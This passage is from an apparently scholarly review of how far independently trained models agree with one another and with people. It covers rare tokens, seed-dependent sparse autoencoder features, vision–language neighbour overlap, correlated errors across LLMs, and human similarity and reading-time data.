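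The tokens classed as "rare" may also be more common than that word suggests. Fehlauer and colleagues say in their main text that they counted frequency over the whole validation set, a large body of held-out text, but their appendix says they counted it in their own sample. If the appendix is right, a token that occurred once in 4,662 would fall in the rarest group. That is about as often as the 400th most common word would appear in the imaginary million-word text used earlier to illustrate Zipf's law.

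The comparison is also between tokens rather than concepts. Many of the tokens with the highest divergence are fragments such as "LEY", "agn" and "hor", and many with the lowest are endings such as "ptions", which the preceding letters largely determine. A model's predictions for the rest of a surname might be uncertain even if it represents the person well. Two models could also both predict "civet" in the right place but associate quite different things with it. The text was in English, so the result does not show what would happen in a language with little training text.

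Runs differ in their answers to questions as well as in the next words they predict. van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' multiple-choice answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. With four options chosen equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to five questions in eight. Runs of the same size still had very similar accuracy, so two models with the same score may be getting different questions right.

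### Traces of the random start

One likely source of these differences is the random values a model starts with, which training never fully erases. A language model has a vector, called an input embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts a token's vector only when that token appears in the text, so the vectors for rare tokens are seldom adjusted.

In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) tracked these tables through the training of two much larger models, using 153 saved copies of Pythia 12B (12 billion parameters) and 186 of OLMo 7B (7 billion). They divided the thousand most common words into ten groups by frequency. They then used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between a group's words at each point in training with the distances at the end.

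The hundred most common words settled into their final arrangement soonest, and they were the only group whose final arrangement had no correlation with the random starting one. Less common words kept some trace of their starting positions because they occurred less often, even though their vectors moved more per occurrence than those of common words. Rare technical nouns and their plurals stood out among the pairs of words that moved closest together in the last 85 per cent of training, so the models were still learning basic facts about such words late on.

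Each of these models is a single run, so the study does not measure agreement between seeds. Its connection to agreement is an inference from the fact that two runs begin from unrelated random values. Whatever remains of those values after training should differ between the runs and reduce their agreement. The effect could be larger for rare words, which the study did not test. All the words it used were among the thousand most common of about 28,000 whole words and word beginnings in the vocabulary. Many rarer words have no vector of their own because the model splits them into fragments.

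However, a trace of the starting values is not necessarily harmful. The correlation between word-vector similarities and one set of human similarity ratings reached roughly its final level within 10,000 steps, early in training. The vectors have thousands of dimensions, and later layers may not use a leftover random component. Papadimitriou and Prince also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of frequency from that of grammatical function.

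### Sparse autoencoders and features that depend on the seed

The later layers are harder to examine. Each activation value in a layer tends to respond to several unrelated things, so looking at the values one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's whole vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For an activation vector *h*, it computes

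*z* = σ(*W*_enc · *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec · *z* + *b*_dec

Each column of *W*_dec is a direction, and the matching entry of *z* gives its strength. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. In the common TopK version, it keeps only the *k* largest. Training adjusts the weights, *W*, and the offsets, *b*, to bring the reconstruction *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. Researchers call each direction, together with its strengths, a feature, and they interpret it by reading the passages in which it is active. For example, one feature is active on adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes".

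Many researchers hoped that these features were the model's own basic units, so that a complete list would show everything the model represents. If there is only one such list, two autoencoders trained on the same model should both find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order, so that only the autoencoders' random starting values differed.

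Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the directions that detect the feature and for those that rebuild the vector. Of the roughly 33,000 features, 42 per cent were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, they used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, and the figure was 30 per cent. When they compared nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others.

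Features that were rarely active were the least likely to reappear, which fits the pattern for rare words. However, a significant number of unshared features were active more often than shared ones. Some unshared features were also meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, a narrow, specialised category with a clear description. The other autoencoder had no close equivalent.

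A pessimist might conclude that most of what researchers find inside a model, especially about specialised matters, is an accident of one training run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide the best reason to resist that conclusion. They trained 96 autoencoders on a single layer of GPT-2, again changing only the autoencoder's seed. For each feature *i* in one autoencoder they calculated

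*p*_i = (number of other autoencoders with a matching feature) / 95

where a match requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. Some 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because the test was easier. It compared only the directions that rebuild the vector, and the autoencoders had half as many features as those on Pythia. Paulo and Belrose had themselves found that overlap falls as the number of features grows.

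The unstable features in GPT-2 were active at 0.18 per cent of text positions, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. The unstable features also tended to be more superficial. Automatically written descriptions of them mentioned substrings, such as a particular run of letters within a word, 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases.

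Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features mattered by removing them from the reconstruction, putting the altered vector back into GPT-2 and measuring how much worse its predictions became. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, to allow for the difference in how often they were active. Removing the unstable features still harmed the predictions much less.

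Their most important finding is that the unstable features of one autoencoder, taken together, occupied nearly the same limited region, or subspace, of GPT-2's activation space as those of another. Changing the seed mostly changed how the autoencoder divided this region into features, much as two surveyors can map the same field with different axes.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could happen using artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the eighty almost every time, but recovered individual features from the plane only about a quarter of the time. Crowding into a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, although the experiment does not prove that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2. With more training, the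 unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

This weakens the pessimistic reading a good deal for ordinary text, but less for unusual cases. The removal test averages over running text, so a feature that barely affects the average could still be important in the few passages that depend on it. All 96 autoencoders were also used on the same GPT-2, so the shared subspace was found in only one language model. Neither study shows whether two separately trained language models would have the same subspace or the same features.

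A feature is a direction that helps to rebuild a vector, not necessarily a whole concept. A model's concept of a civet could be spread over dozens of features, and two autoencoders could divide that same concept differently. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating features as a useful way of breaking up activations rather than as a list of what the model really uses. Gerasimov and colleagues applied autoencoders to a GPT-2 with random parameters and found that hardly any features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of those features could still score well. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature corresponds to a concept.

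Features with similar directions may not have similar effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared the effect of removing a feature from an image model with that of removing its match from a sparse autoencoder trained with a different random seed. The two removals changed the model's output in nearly the same way for 12 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. When Li shuffled the matches at random, no pair had such similar effects.

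### The lack of repeated runs at larger sizes

Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement improves with model size, so their result for rare tokens may not hold in models far larger than 410 million parameters. However, the improvement is an average over all tokens, and by itself it does not show that agreement on rare tokens reaches the level of agreement on common ones. No one seems to have repeated their frequency comparison on larger models.

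In the closest thing to a repetition, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. Average scores hardly varied. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the models answered about 43 per cent of questions correctly, with a typical standard deviation between models of less than half a percentage point. But the paper does not break the scores down by word frequency, and two models with the same score could be right about the same questions or about entirely different ones. The small Pythia models agreed moderately in their answers, which is a reason not to assume that these larger models were right about the same questions.

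Cost is the main obstacle to training the same model several times. *Pythia* (2023) estimates that training its original family of models with 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, and it uses only one. Using a single seed is still common. *SPICE* (2026), a study of how to spread training over many machines, uses one seed for each arrangement and cites the expense of repeating runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses three seeds for its most important comparison at 3 billion parameters, but it reports task scores rather than agreement on rare words.

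The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained would suit the missing test well. They are 17 times the size of the largest models in the frequency comparison, and the researchers saved 21 copies of each during training. But according to van der Wal and colleagues, those copies were not publicly available as of 2025.

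## Evidence from comparing independently built models

Models from different developers are far easier to obtain than repeated training runs of one large design, so researchers have compared many more of them. But these models can differ in training data, architecture and type of input at once, which makes the cause of a disagreement harder to identify. The comparisons are more useful for finding out how detailed the agreement is and how it changes on unfamiliar material.

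### Pictures and captions

Koepke and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of Wikipedia pictures and captions with far more items to choose neighbours from. They measured how much the nearest neighbours in DINOv2, a vision model, overlapped with those in OpenLLaMA, a language model, using the same 1,024 items in each test. The overlap at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 when the neighbours had to come from those 1,024 items to 0.008 when they could come from a collection of 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

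If one item in a hundred shows a car, a set of 1,024 items contains about ten cars, so any two models that can recognise a car will give it nearly the same ten neighbours. A set of 15 million contains 150,000 cars, and each model has to pick ten of them, so two models can make different but sensible choices. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, the vision model picks a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that mentions the same model of car.

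If *k* grows with the collection so that the list always covers 1% of it, a car's neighbours are again roughly all the cars. Measured this way, the overlap stayed about the same from 1,024 items to 15 million. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

When Koepke and colleagues compared two language models, or two vision models, on the same enlarged collections, the overlap remained between 0.35 and 0.62, so collection size alone does not explain the weaker agreement between vision and language models. Brief captions do not fully explain it either. The researchers had a language model write much longer descriptions of photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into classes. Agreement improved until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. At that point, the correlation between a vision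 model's distances and a language model's distances was only 51 to 58 per cent as high as the correlation between two vision models.

Agreement between vision and language models does not simply weaken as categories get narrower. Within a single ImageNet class, it reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between two vision models, a larger share than across all the photographs together.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, to check whether better language models still match vision models more closely, as Huh and colleagues had found. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by how well they predicted text, but it levelled off when they ranked them by scores on tests of science, general knowledge and reasoning. With a million items, the trend disappeared at *k* = 10 but returned when *k* was a hundredth of the collection. Better language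 models have apparently improved the match on broad categories more than on details. The researchers tested only one family of vision models, so they can't rule out that better vision models would help.

Fine distinctions also arise among common things. Cars are among the most common objects in photographs, and the two kinds of model still disagree about which cars are most alike. Models can also agree about rare things at a coarse level, as when two models both place civets among small mammals. Koepke and colleagues did not sort their items by how common they were, so their results cannot show that agreement is weaker for rare concepts. The results are still relevant because many unusual concepts depend on fine distinctions. For example, a model could have a good category for bad smells without distinguishing *plʔeŋ* from the others.

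### Agreement after a correction for chance

Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, question whether the scores are comparable between models. They identify two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike. First, measures that cover every pair of items tend to rise with the number of values in each vector, even for unrelated models. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

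Their correction starts by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures. The researcher recalculates the score for 200 such shuffles and finds the threshold *τ* that only about one shuffle in twenty exceeds. For an observed score *s* with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

*s*_cal = max { (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0 }

A raw score of 0.30 becomes about 0.29 if *τ* is 0.02, but only 0.13 if *τ* is 0.20. The shuffling procedure repeats the search for the best pair of layers, so the threshold also accounts for high scores that arise by chance when many pairs are tried.

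Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 pictures and captions. One of their global measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all the items at once. Calibration reduced its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. After calibration, the models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on the overall arrangement of items.

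Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods are not very local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about one in a hundred, and at that setting a car's neighbours are just the other cars. In their view, the local agreement that survived and the global agreement that vanished both measure the same coarse overlap. Calibration could not have revealed this, because it removes only agreement due to chance, and the coarse agreement is real.

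Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, try to reconcile these findings by ranking the standards each study used by strictness. If two models agree on every distance, they must also agree on the order of the distances, and if they agree on the order, they must have the same neighbours. The reverse does not hold, since squaring every distance in a model, for instance, changes the distances but not each item's neighbours. The full Platonic hypothesis concerns all distances, but its main evidence concerns neighbours, so two models can pass the neighbour test and still fail the distance test.

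On this view, the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found comes at least partly from a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. Shi and colleagues measured this effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Their figures imply that each doubling of the set cut overlap by about a third between vision and language models, by about a seventh between two vision models, and by less than 1 per cent between two Pythia models with different random seeds. The overlap expected by chance would halve with each doubling. Since every pair faced the same change of scale, the differences between these rates must come from the models. So even if scale explains part of the collapse, models that learn from different kinds of input still lose agreement fastest as the comparison gets finer.

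Shi and colleagues more strongly dispute the claim that global convergence disappears, arguing that calibrating the best match over all layers can produce this result. In three of four families of language models, that procedure removed, reversed or greatly weakened the rise of CKA with model size. When they fixed the layers in advance, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four. However, two of the families contained only three model sizes, and the trends can also depend on how the vectors are scaled. In one family, a different scaling method turned strong upward trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap into strong downward ones. Whether models converge globally as they grow is an open question, and even the local trend depends on choices that have little to do with concepts.

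### Scientific models on unfamiliar molecules

Unlike these studies, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, in a specialised field. It compares 59 models that represent molecules, materials or proteins. Some take the positions of atoms in space, some take chemical structures written as text, and a few are general language models. Models with quite different inputs arranged small molecules in noticeably similar ways.

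The researchers' main comparison was between a collection of materials and a collection of large, complex molecules. Most of the models that take atomic positions as input had trained on the materials, and the molecules were very different from anything in their training data. On the materials, the models that best predicted a structure's energy also had the most similar representations. The weaker models' representations differed both from the best model's and from one another's.

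Nearly all the models did poorly on the unfamiliar molecules, and they converged on similar representations that lacked much of the information needed to describe large molecules. On familiar materials, models trained on the same data were most alike, even when their designs differed, but on unfamiliar molecules, models with the same design were most alike.

Overlap between near neighbours was lower for the unfamiliar molecules, as the scarcity explanation would predict, but agreement over the whole arrangement was higher. By analogy, two people who know no Chinese might both sort characters by how many strokes they seem to have. Their arrangements would look broadly alike, with simple characters at one end and dense ones at the other, even though neither person understood the characters and they would often disagree about which two were closest.

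The noise calculation left out this source of shared error. The models make the same mistakes here because their designs are similar and their training data did not cover the inputs, rather than because they learned from the same few examples.

The result is limited as evidence about rare concepts because it rests mainly on one pair of collections, and these differ in more than familiarity. Large molecules are unlike materials in size and structure. Molecules absent from training are also a more extreme case than a word that occurs five times. Still, the result is the clearest demonstration that agreement between models need not decline in every case when inputs are unfamiliar. Edamadaka and colleagues also found an exception among familiar inputs. One model predicted the energies of small molecules well but had a representation unlike those of other strong models. It did considerably worse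 than one of those models on a more varied set of molecules, which suggests that its disagreement with them was, in this case, a sign of narrow competence.

### Blind spots in image generators

Image generators allow a more direct test of the effect of frequency, because researchers can compare the images a model generates with those in its training data. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 captioned images from a large web collection and had four generators produce new images from the same captions. They ran the real and generated images through a vision model and a sparse autoencoder, and treated each of the autoencoder's 32,000 features as a concept.

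For each concept, let *d* be its average strength in the generated images minus its average strength in the real ones. The score is

*δ* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

which is 0.5 when the concept is equally strong in both. The researchers called a concept suppressed if *δ* was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the blank white areas of documents. Palm trees and wooden backgrounds were among the exaggerated ones.

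Concepts that were common in the real images tended to have small discrepancies, while rare ones, especially those the generators underused, often had large ones, as the scarcity explanation predicts. However, Bohacek and colleagues present the relationship as a scatter plot without a coefficient, so its strength is uncertain. They also warn that 10,000 images may be too few to capture rare concepts, and a concept that appears in only a handful of images will have an unreliable score. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, since blank paper is a familiar subject and still had a large discrepancy.

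The generators shared only some of these blind spots. Scores for two versions of Stable Diffusion, which have much the same design and training, correlated at 0.82. The older version's scores correlated at 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. All four models failed to produce clean white documents, but only Kandinsky left out a cooking pan mentioned in its caption. Bohacek and colleagues looked for concepts that just one model exaggerated and found no clear examples. They do not report whether the models agreed less on rare concepts than on common ones, which is the comparison most relevant here. All four models are also now several generations old.

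### The same wrong answers

Researchers can compare language models' answers instead of their representations. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, because two models that both answer correctly will agree whether or not they have anything else in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

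Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that results of this kind depend on what counts as independence. Suppose two models have no influence in common, and each gets 90 per cent of easy questions and 30 per cent of hard ones right. If half the questions are easy, each model has an overall accuracy of 60 per cent. A calculation based on that accuracy alone predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 52 per cent of the questions (0.6² + 0.4²). Differences in difficulty alone raise the actual figure to 70 per cent, the average of 82 per cent on the easy questions and 58 per cent on the hard ones.

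To allow for this, Jo and colleagues estimated the chance that model *j* answers item *i* correctly as

P(correct) = Φ(*a*_i · *θ*_j + *d*_i)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* reflects how easy the item is, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They treated every answer option as an item of its own, so a tempting wrong option counts as difficult to reject. With this allowance, much of the excess agreement vanished, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

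In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone. Those models appeared nearly independent, because any mistake they all made looked like a hard question. The correlation returned when the researchers added other developers' models. They say they cannot tell whether the models in their first experiment were truly independent or so alike that the method could not detect their similarity. This matters a great deal for obscure questions, which tend to be ones that most models get wrong. But shared errors will mislead anyone who takes agreement as a sign that an answer is right, whether the cause is a common flaw or a tempting wrong option.

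No published comparison seems to have sorted the wrong answers that models share by how obscure the question is. Indirect evidence suggests that models agree on a wrong answer more often when an obscure question has an obvious but mistaken answer, and less often when it has none.

In specialised fields, models sometimes give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, 87 per cent of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. This average can be high because few models fail. If two models guess at random among three wrong options, the more popular choice accounts for two-thirds of their answers on average. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a better idea of why models share errors. Four models from different families were unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 expert science questions, but on none of 530 mathematics problems.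 In one of the six, all four recognised an energy as that of a well-known line in the radio spectrum of hydrogen and answered accordingly, but the correct answer was a cold gas between the stars. The numbers are small, and the paper counts only four of the six as genuine shared errors. In another small test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 12 questions on which GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, which was not significantly more than chance would produce.

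A tendency to give familiar answers would explain why different models make the same mistakes. According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), when language models get a fact wrong, they tend to name something better known than the correct answer, or something that often appears alongside the subject of the question. A model asked who directed an obscure film may wrongly name a famous director or the film's producer. Much the same people are famous in every large collection of web text, so separate models would often give the same wrong name.

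Models agree less when they must invent an answer without such a default. Language models that write computer code sometimes refer to software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that, on average, only 22 per cent of the invented names in the combined list of two recent models came from both. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that, in the programming language Rust, 55 per cent of invented modules came from more than one model, compared with only 25 per cent of other inventions. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data lead models to the same confusions about modules, while the other errors depend more on context.

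Agreement also seems to fall when models know so little that they are guessing. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in several languages, includes several types of wrong answer, some closer to the right one than others. In Amharic, where the models performed near chance, their errors were spread almost evenly across these types. Guessing would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that the models disagreed with one another on individual questions.

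In open-ended writing, models also agree less once they move away from well-known subjects. For *LLMpedia* (2026), three language models each wrote an encyclopedia from the same starting topic, choosing further subjects as they went. Only 7.3 per cent of the subjects appeared in all three. These were mostly subjects that Wikipedia also covers, while the models' choices differed more among obscure ones. The models were not necessarily less accurate on obscure subjects. Outside sources could confirm fewer of their statements, but the share of checkable statements that were true hardly changed. Choosing different subjects is also a weaker form of disagreement than giving different answers about the same subject. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) found a similar pattern within a single model, where repeated attempts to extract its knowledge gave more similar results for popular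 entities than for obscure ones.

Models can fail on the same obscure question without giving the same answer. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), all 30 models missed 362 everyday questions, 4.2 per cent of the total, including one about the colour of a Belgian beer's label. Only 0.6 per cent of the history questions were missed by every model. These results show which subjects are hard for models in general, but not whether the models share mistaken beliefs about them.

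In *Shared Imagination* (2024), language models wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts they had made up, and other models tried to answer them. The 13 models chose the "correct" option 54 per cent of the time on average. Since the questions had no true answers, the models must have relied on shared habits in judging which answer looked plausible. The models are old, but the experiment shows that models can agree without any knowledge of the subject, at least when they choose from listed options.

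Shared errors reduce the value of asking several models the same question. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judged other models' answers, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions that *n* correlated ones are worth is

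*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *n* = 10 and *r* = 0.21, this comes to about 3.5, which matches the figure Hossain and colleagues report. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies.

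## Evidence from comparing models with people

Models can agree with one another and all be wrong, so testing whether they use a word as people do requires answers from people. People also disagree with one another. If half of English speakers think a civet is more like a cat and half think it is more like a weasel, no model can agree with them all.

### The human agreement ceiling

The fair standard for a model is how well people agree with one another, called the human agreement ceiling. Researchers often measure it by having several raters score word pairs for similarity, then correlating one rater's scores with another's.

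The ceiling set by human agreement can be higher for rare words than for common ones, but it depends heavily on who does the rating. *Card-660* (2018) reports that two raters typically correlate at 0.67 on SimLex-999, a list of common words. The paper also introduced a list of 660 pairs involving rare words, on which its own raters reached 0.89. *Out-of-Vocabulary Embedding Imputation with Grounded Language Information by Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports agreement of only 0.41 on an older list, the Stanford Rare Word set.

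*Card-660* attributes its high agreement figure to using experts instead of online workers. The experts also reviewed their disagreements, and the figure was 0.80 before this review. People who know a technical term may agree about it more closely than they would about an everyday word, because the term has one narrow use, while people who don't know it can only guess.

The ceiling also depends on how many people the researchers average. Suppose that every rater's scores combine a judgement that all raters share with random noise of their own, and that any two raters correlate at *r*. A model that reproduced the shared judgement exactly would correlate with the average of *m* raters at

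√[ *m* · *r* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*) ]

Treating the three published figures as values of *r* gives the highest correlations that a model could reach:

| Word list | Two raters with each other | Perfect model with one rater | Perfect model with the average of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford Rare Word | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Card-660 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

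On the Stanford list, the highest correlation a model could reach with single raters is 0.64, but the same correlation with the average of ten raters would be far below the maximum.

Much of the disagreement that this calculation treats as noise is stable. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about ten animals and half about ten politicians. Each participant had one target, such as "finch", and chose which of two others was more similar to it, for all 36 possible pairs. Every question came up twice, and participants repeated their answer in 88 per cent of cases, so most of them were not guessing.

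Agreement between participants was much lower, averaging 50 per cent, which Marti and colleagues take to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The figure is hard to interpret because it falls as low as 33 per cent for some words, whereas random pairs from a large group must agree at least about half the time on a question with only two answers. The measure is probably stricter than a simple count of matching answers.

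Their main analysis sorted participants into groups that gave similar answers. The statistical model they used favours a small number of groups and allows for people who sometimes contradict themselves. Even so, it found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Its basic form is

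estimated total = *S* + [(*n* − 1) / *n*] · *f*₁² / (2 · *f*₂)

where *S* is the number of groups found among *n* people, *f*₁ is the number of groups with a single member and *f*₂ is the number with two. Suppose that 90 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two. The formula then adds about four missing groups, for a total of 14.

Using a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. They estimate that two people chosen at random have a 14 to 70 per cent chance of sharing the same concept of an animal, depending on the animal, and a 13 to 33 per cent chance of sharing the same concept of a politician.

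Participants were mostly unaware of these differences. On every question, they guessed how many people out of a hundred would agree with them, and they tended to say about two-thirds, whatever the true number was. Most people whose answer almost nobody shared still believed they were in the majority.

A variant here is a pattern of answers, which is weaker than a separate definition. The psychologist Susan Gelman, who did not work on the study, told Scientific American in *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* that people do share something, but what they attach to a word may be more idiosyncratic than researchers had thought. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about the same animals and politicians. Nearly all agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful.

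If people fall into groups that answer differently, the average answer may not describe anyone. Suppose half of people class penguins with ostriches and half with seals. A model that placed penguins halfway between the two would match the average exactly but no individual. A model can therefore correlate highly with averaged ratings even if no person holds its concept.

The animals in this study were all familiar. Marti and colleagues expect more variation in answers about edge cases, citing William Labov's 1973 work on cups and bowls, in which people disagreed more about unusual objects than typical ones. The ceiling on a model's agreement with people is therefore likely to be lower for edge cases, and a low score could partly reflect disagreement among the people.

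### Similarity judgements and their word lists

Recent models come close to the ceiling for agreement with people on general vocabulary. *CAT, RAT, MEOW* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 small and mid-sized language models with people on 2,539 sets of three words. For each set, at least 17 people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. The study counted how often the majority's choice was also the word closer to the third in a model's representations.

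The best models matched the majority vote 82 per cent of the time, as often as the average person did. One of these models had only 450 million parameters. A model could in principle match the majority far more often than this, because a majority vote is less noisy than a single person's vote. The comparison also used each model's best-scoring layer, which slightly favours the models.

Models and people also disagree about common words. Most people judged "meow" to be closer to "cat" than "rat" was, but every model that had not been further trained to follow instructions placed "rat" closer. For "dryer", people chose "lint" and the models chose "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge closeness by association while models more often judge it by type, though they warn that a few examples can't establish this.

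The models also reproduced human disagreement poorly. How much closer one of the two words lay to the third in a model was only weakly related to how strongly people agreed in choosing between them, although one might expect the two to be about equally close where people split evenly. The correlation was below 0.4, and it was no higher for larger models.

Whether these findings hold for rare words depends on the word list, which comes from *The Three Terms Task* (Borghesani, Armoza and colleagues, 2023). The list has 10,107 sets of three, made from 6,433 different words, and was built starting from 1,854 concrete objects that people can readily name. It includes some uncommon words, such as "pumpernickel", "kingfisher" and "gurney", but an English speaker could be expected to know them, and on average people learn the words on the list before the age of nine. The list therefore can't show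 how a model handles a term from tax law or a word like *plʔeŋ*.

Borghesani and colleagues report a comparison that may reflect a frequency effect. They asked the same kind of question of 14 sets of older word vectors. When the words were "mallet", "chainsaw" and "tambourine", all 14 made the same choice. When they were "gurney", "ambulance" and "dishtowel", only six sets included all three words, and those six split evenly. Two examples are not enough to establish this effect, but a proper test would take little work because the published data include a frequency score for about four-fifths of the words. Linhardt and colleagues do not break their results down by word frequency.

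*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, a German study by Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), used a list of 40 nouns, some chosen for being infrequent. Forty students picked the odd one out from sets of three, covering every possible set from the list. The study used representational similarity analysis to compare the similarities implied by these choices with those in five models. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for a German GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec. For GPT-2 and BERT, the study used only the fixed vectors that enter the model before any processing, so the low scores probably understate what those models represent.

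The researchers then removed information about one property at a time from the models' vectors and measured agreement again. Removing concreteness, which is how closely a word relates to things people can sense, lowered the correlations by about a fifth on average. Removing word frequency made a significant difference for only one of the five models, and that difference was small.

The experiment shows that models and people do not agree merely because both group common words with common words and rare words with rare ones. It does not show that frequency is irrelevant to agreement, because a model could have no information about frequency in its vectors and still place rare words badly. Testing whether agreement is weaker for rare words would mean comparing the eight infrequent nouns with the eight frequent ones, and so few words would give a very uncertain result. The study also lacks a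 ceiling for individual choices, because its 40 participants judged 247 sets each, giving exactly one judgement for each of the 9,880 sets.

### Reading times and rare words

Reading times provide far more data on word frequency, because researchers can record them for every word of a long text. People slow down at words they do not expect, so if a language model predicts words as a reader does, its surprisal should be higher for words the reader takes longer to read.

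Up to about 2022, better language models matched people's reading times more closely. After that, larger models began to fit worse than smaller ones. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, first clearly explained the role of word frequency in this reversal. They tested 25 models from four families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia), with 70 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from four collections, in which people read short stories, newspaper editorials, an Agatha Christie novel and a mixture of short passages.

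For each model, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted reading time from the model's surprisal and simpler properties, including word length and overall frequency. They divided the words in each collection into five equal groups by frequency and calculated the regression's error in each group. In all four collections, the errors were largest for the rarest fifth of words, where larger models also performed worst relative to smaller ones.

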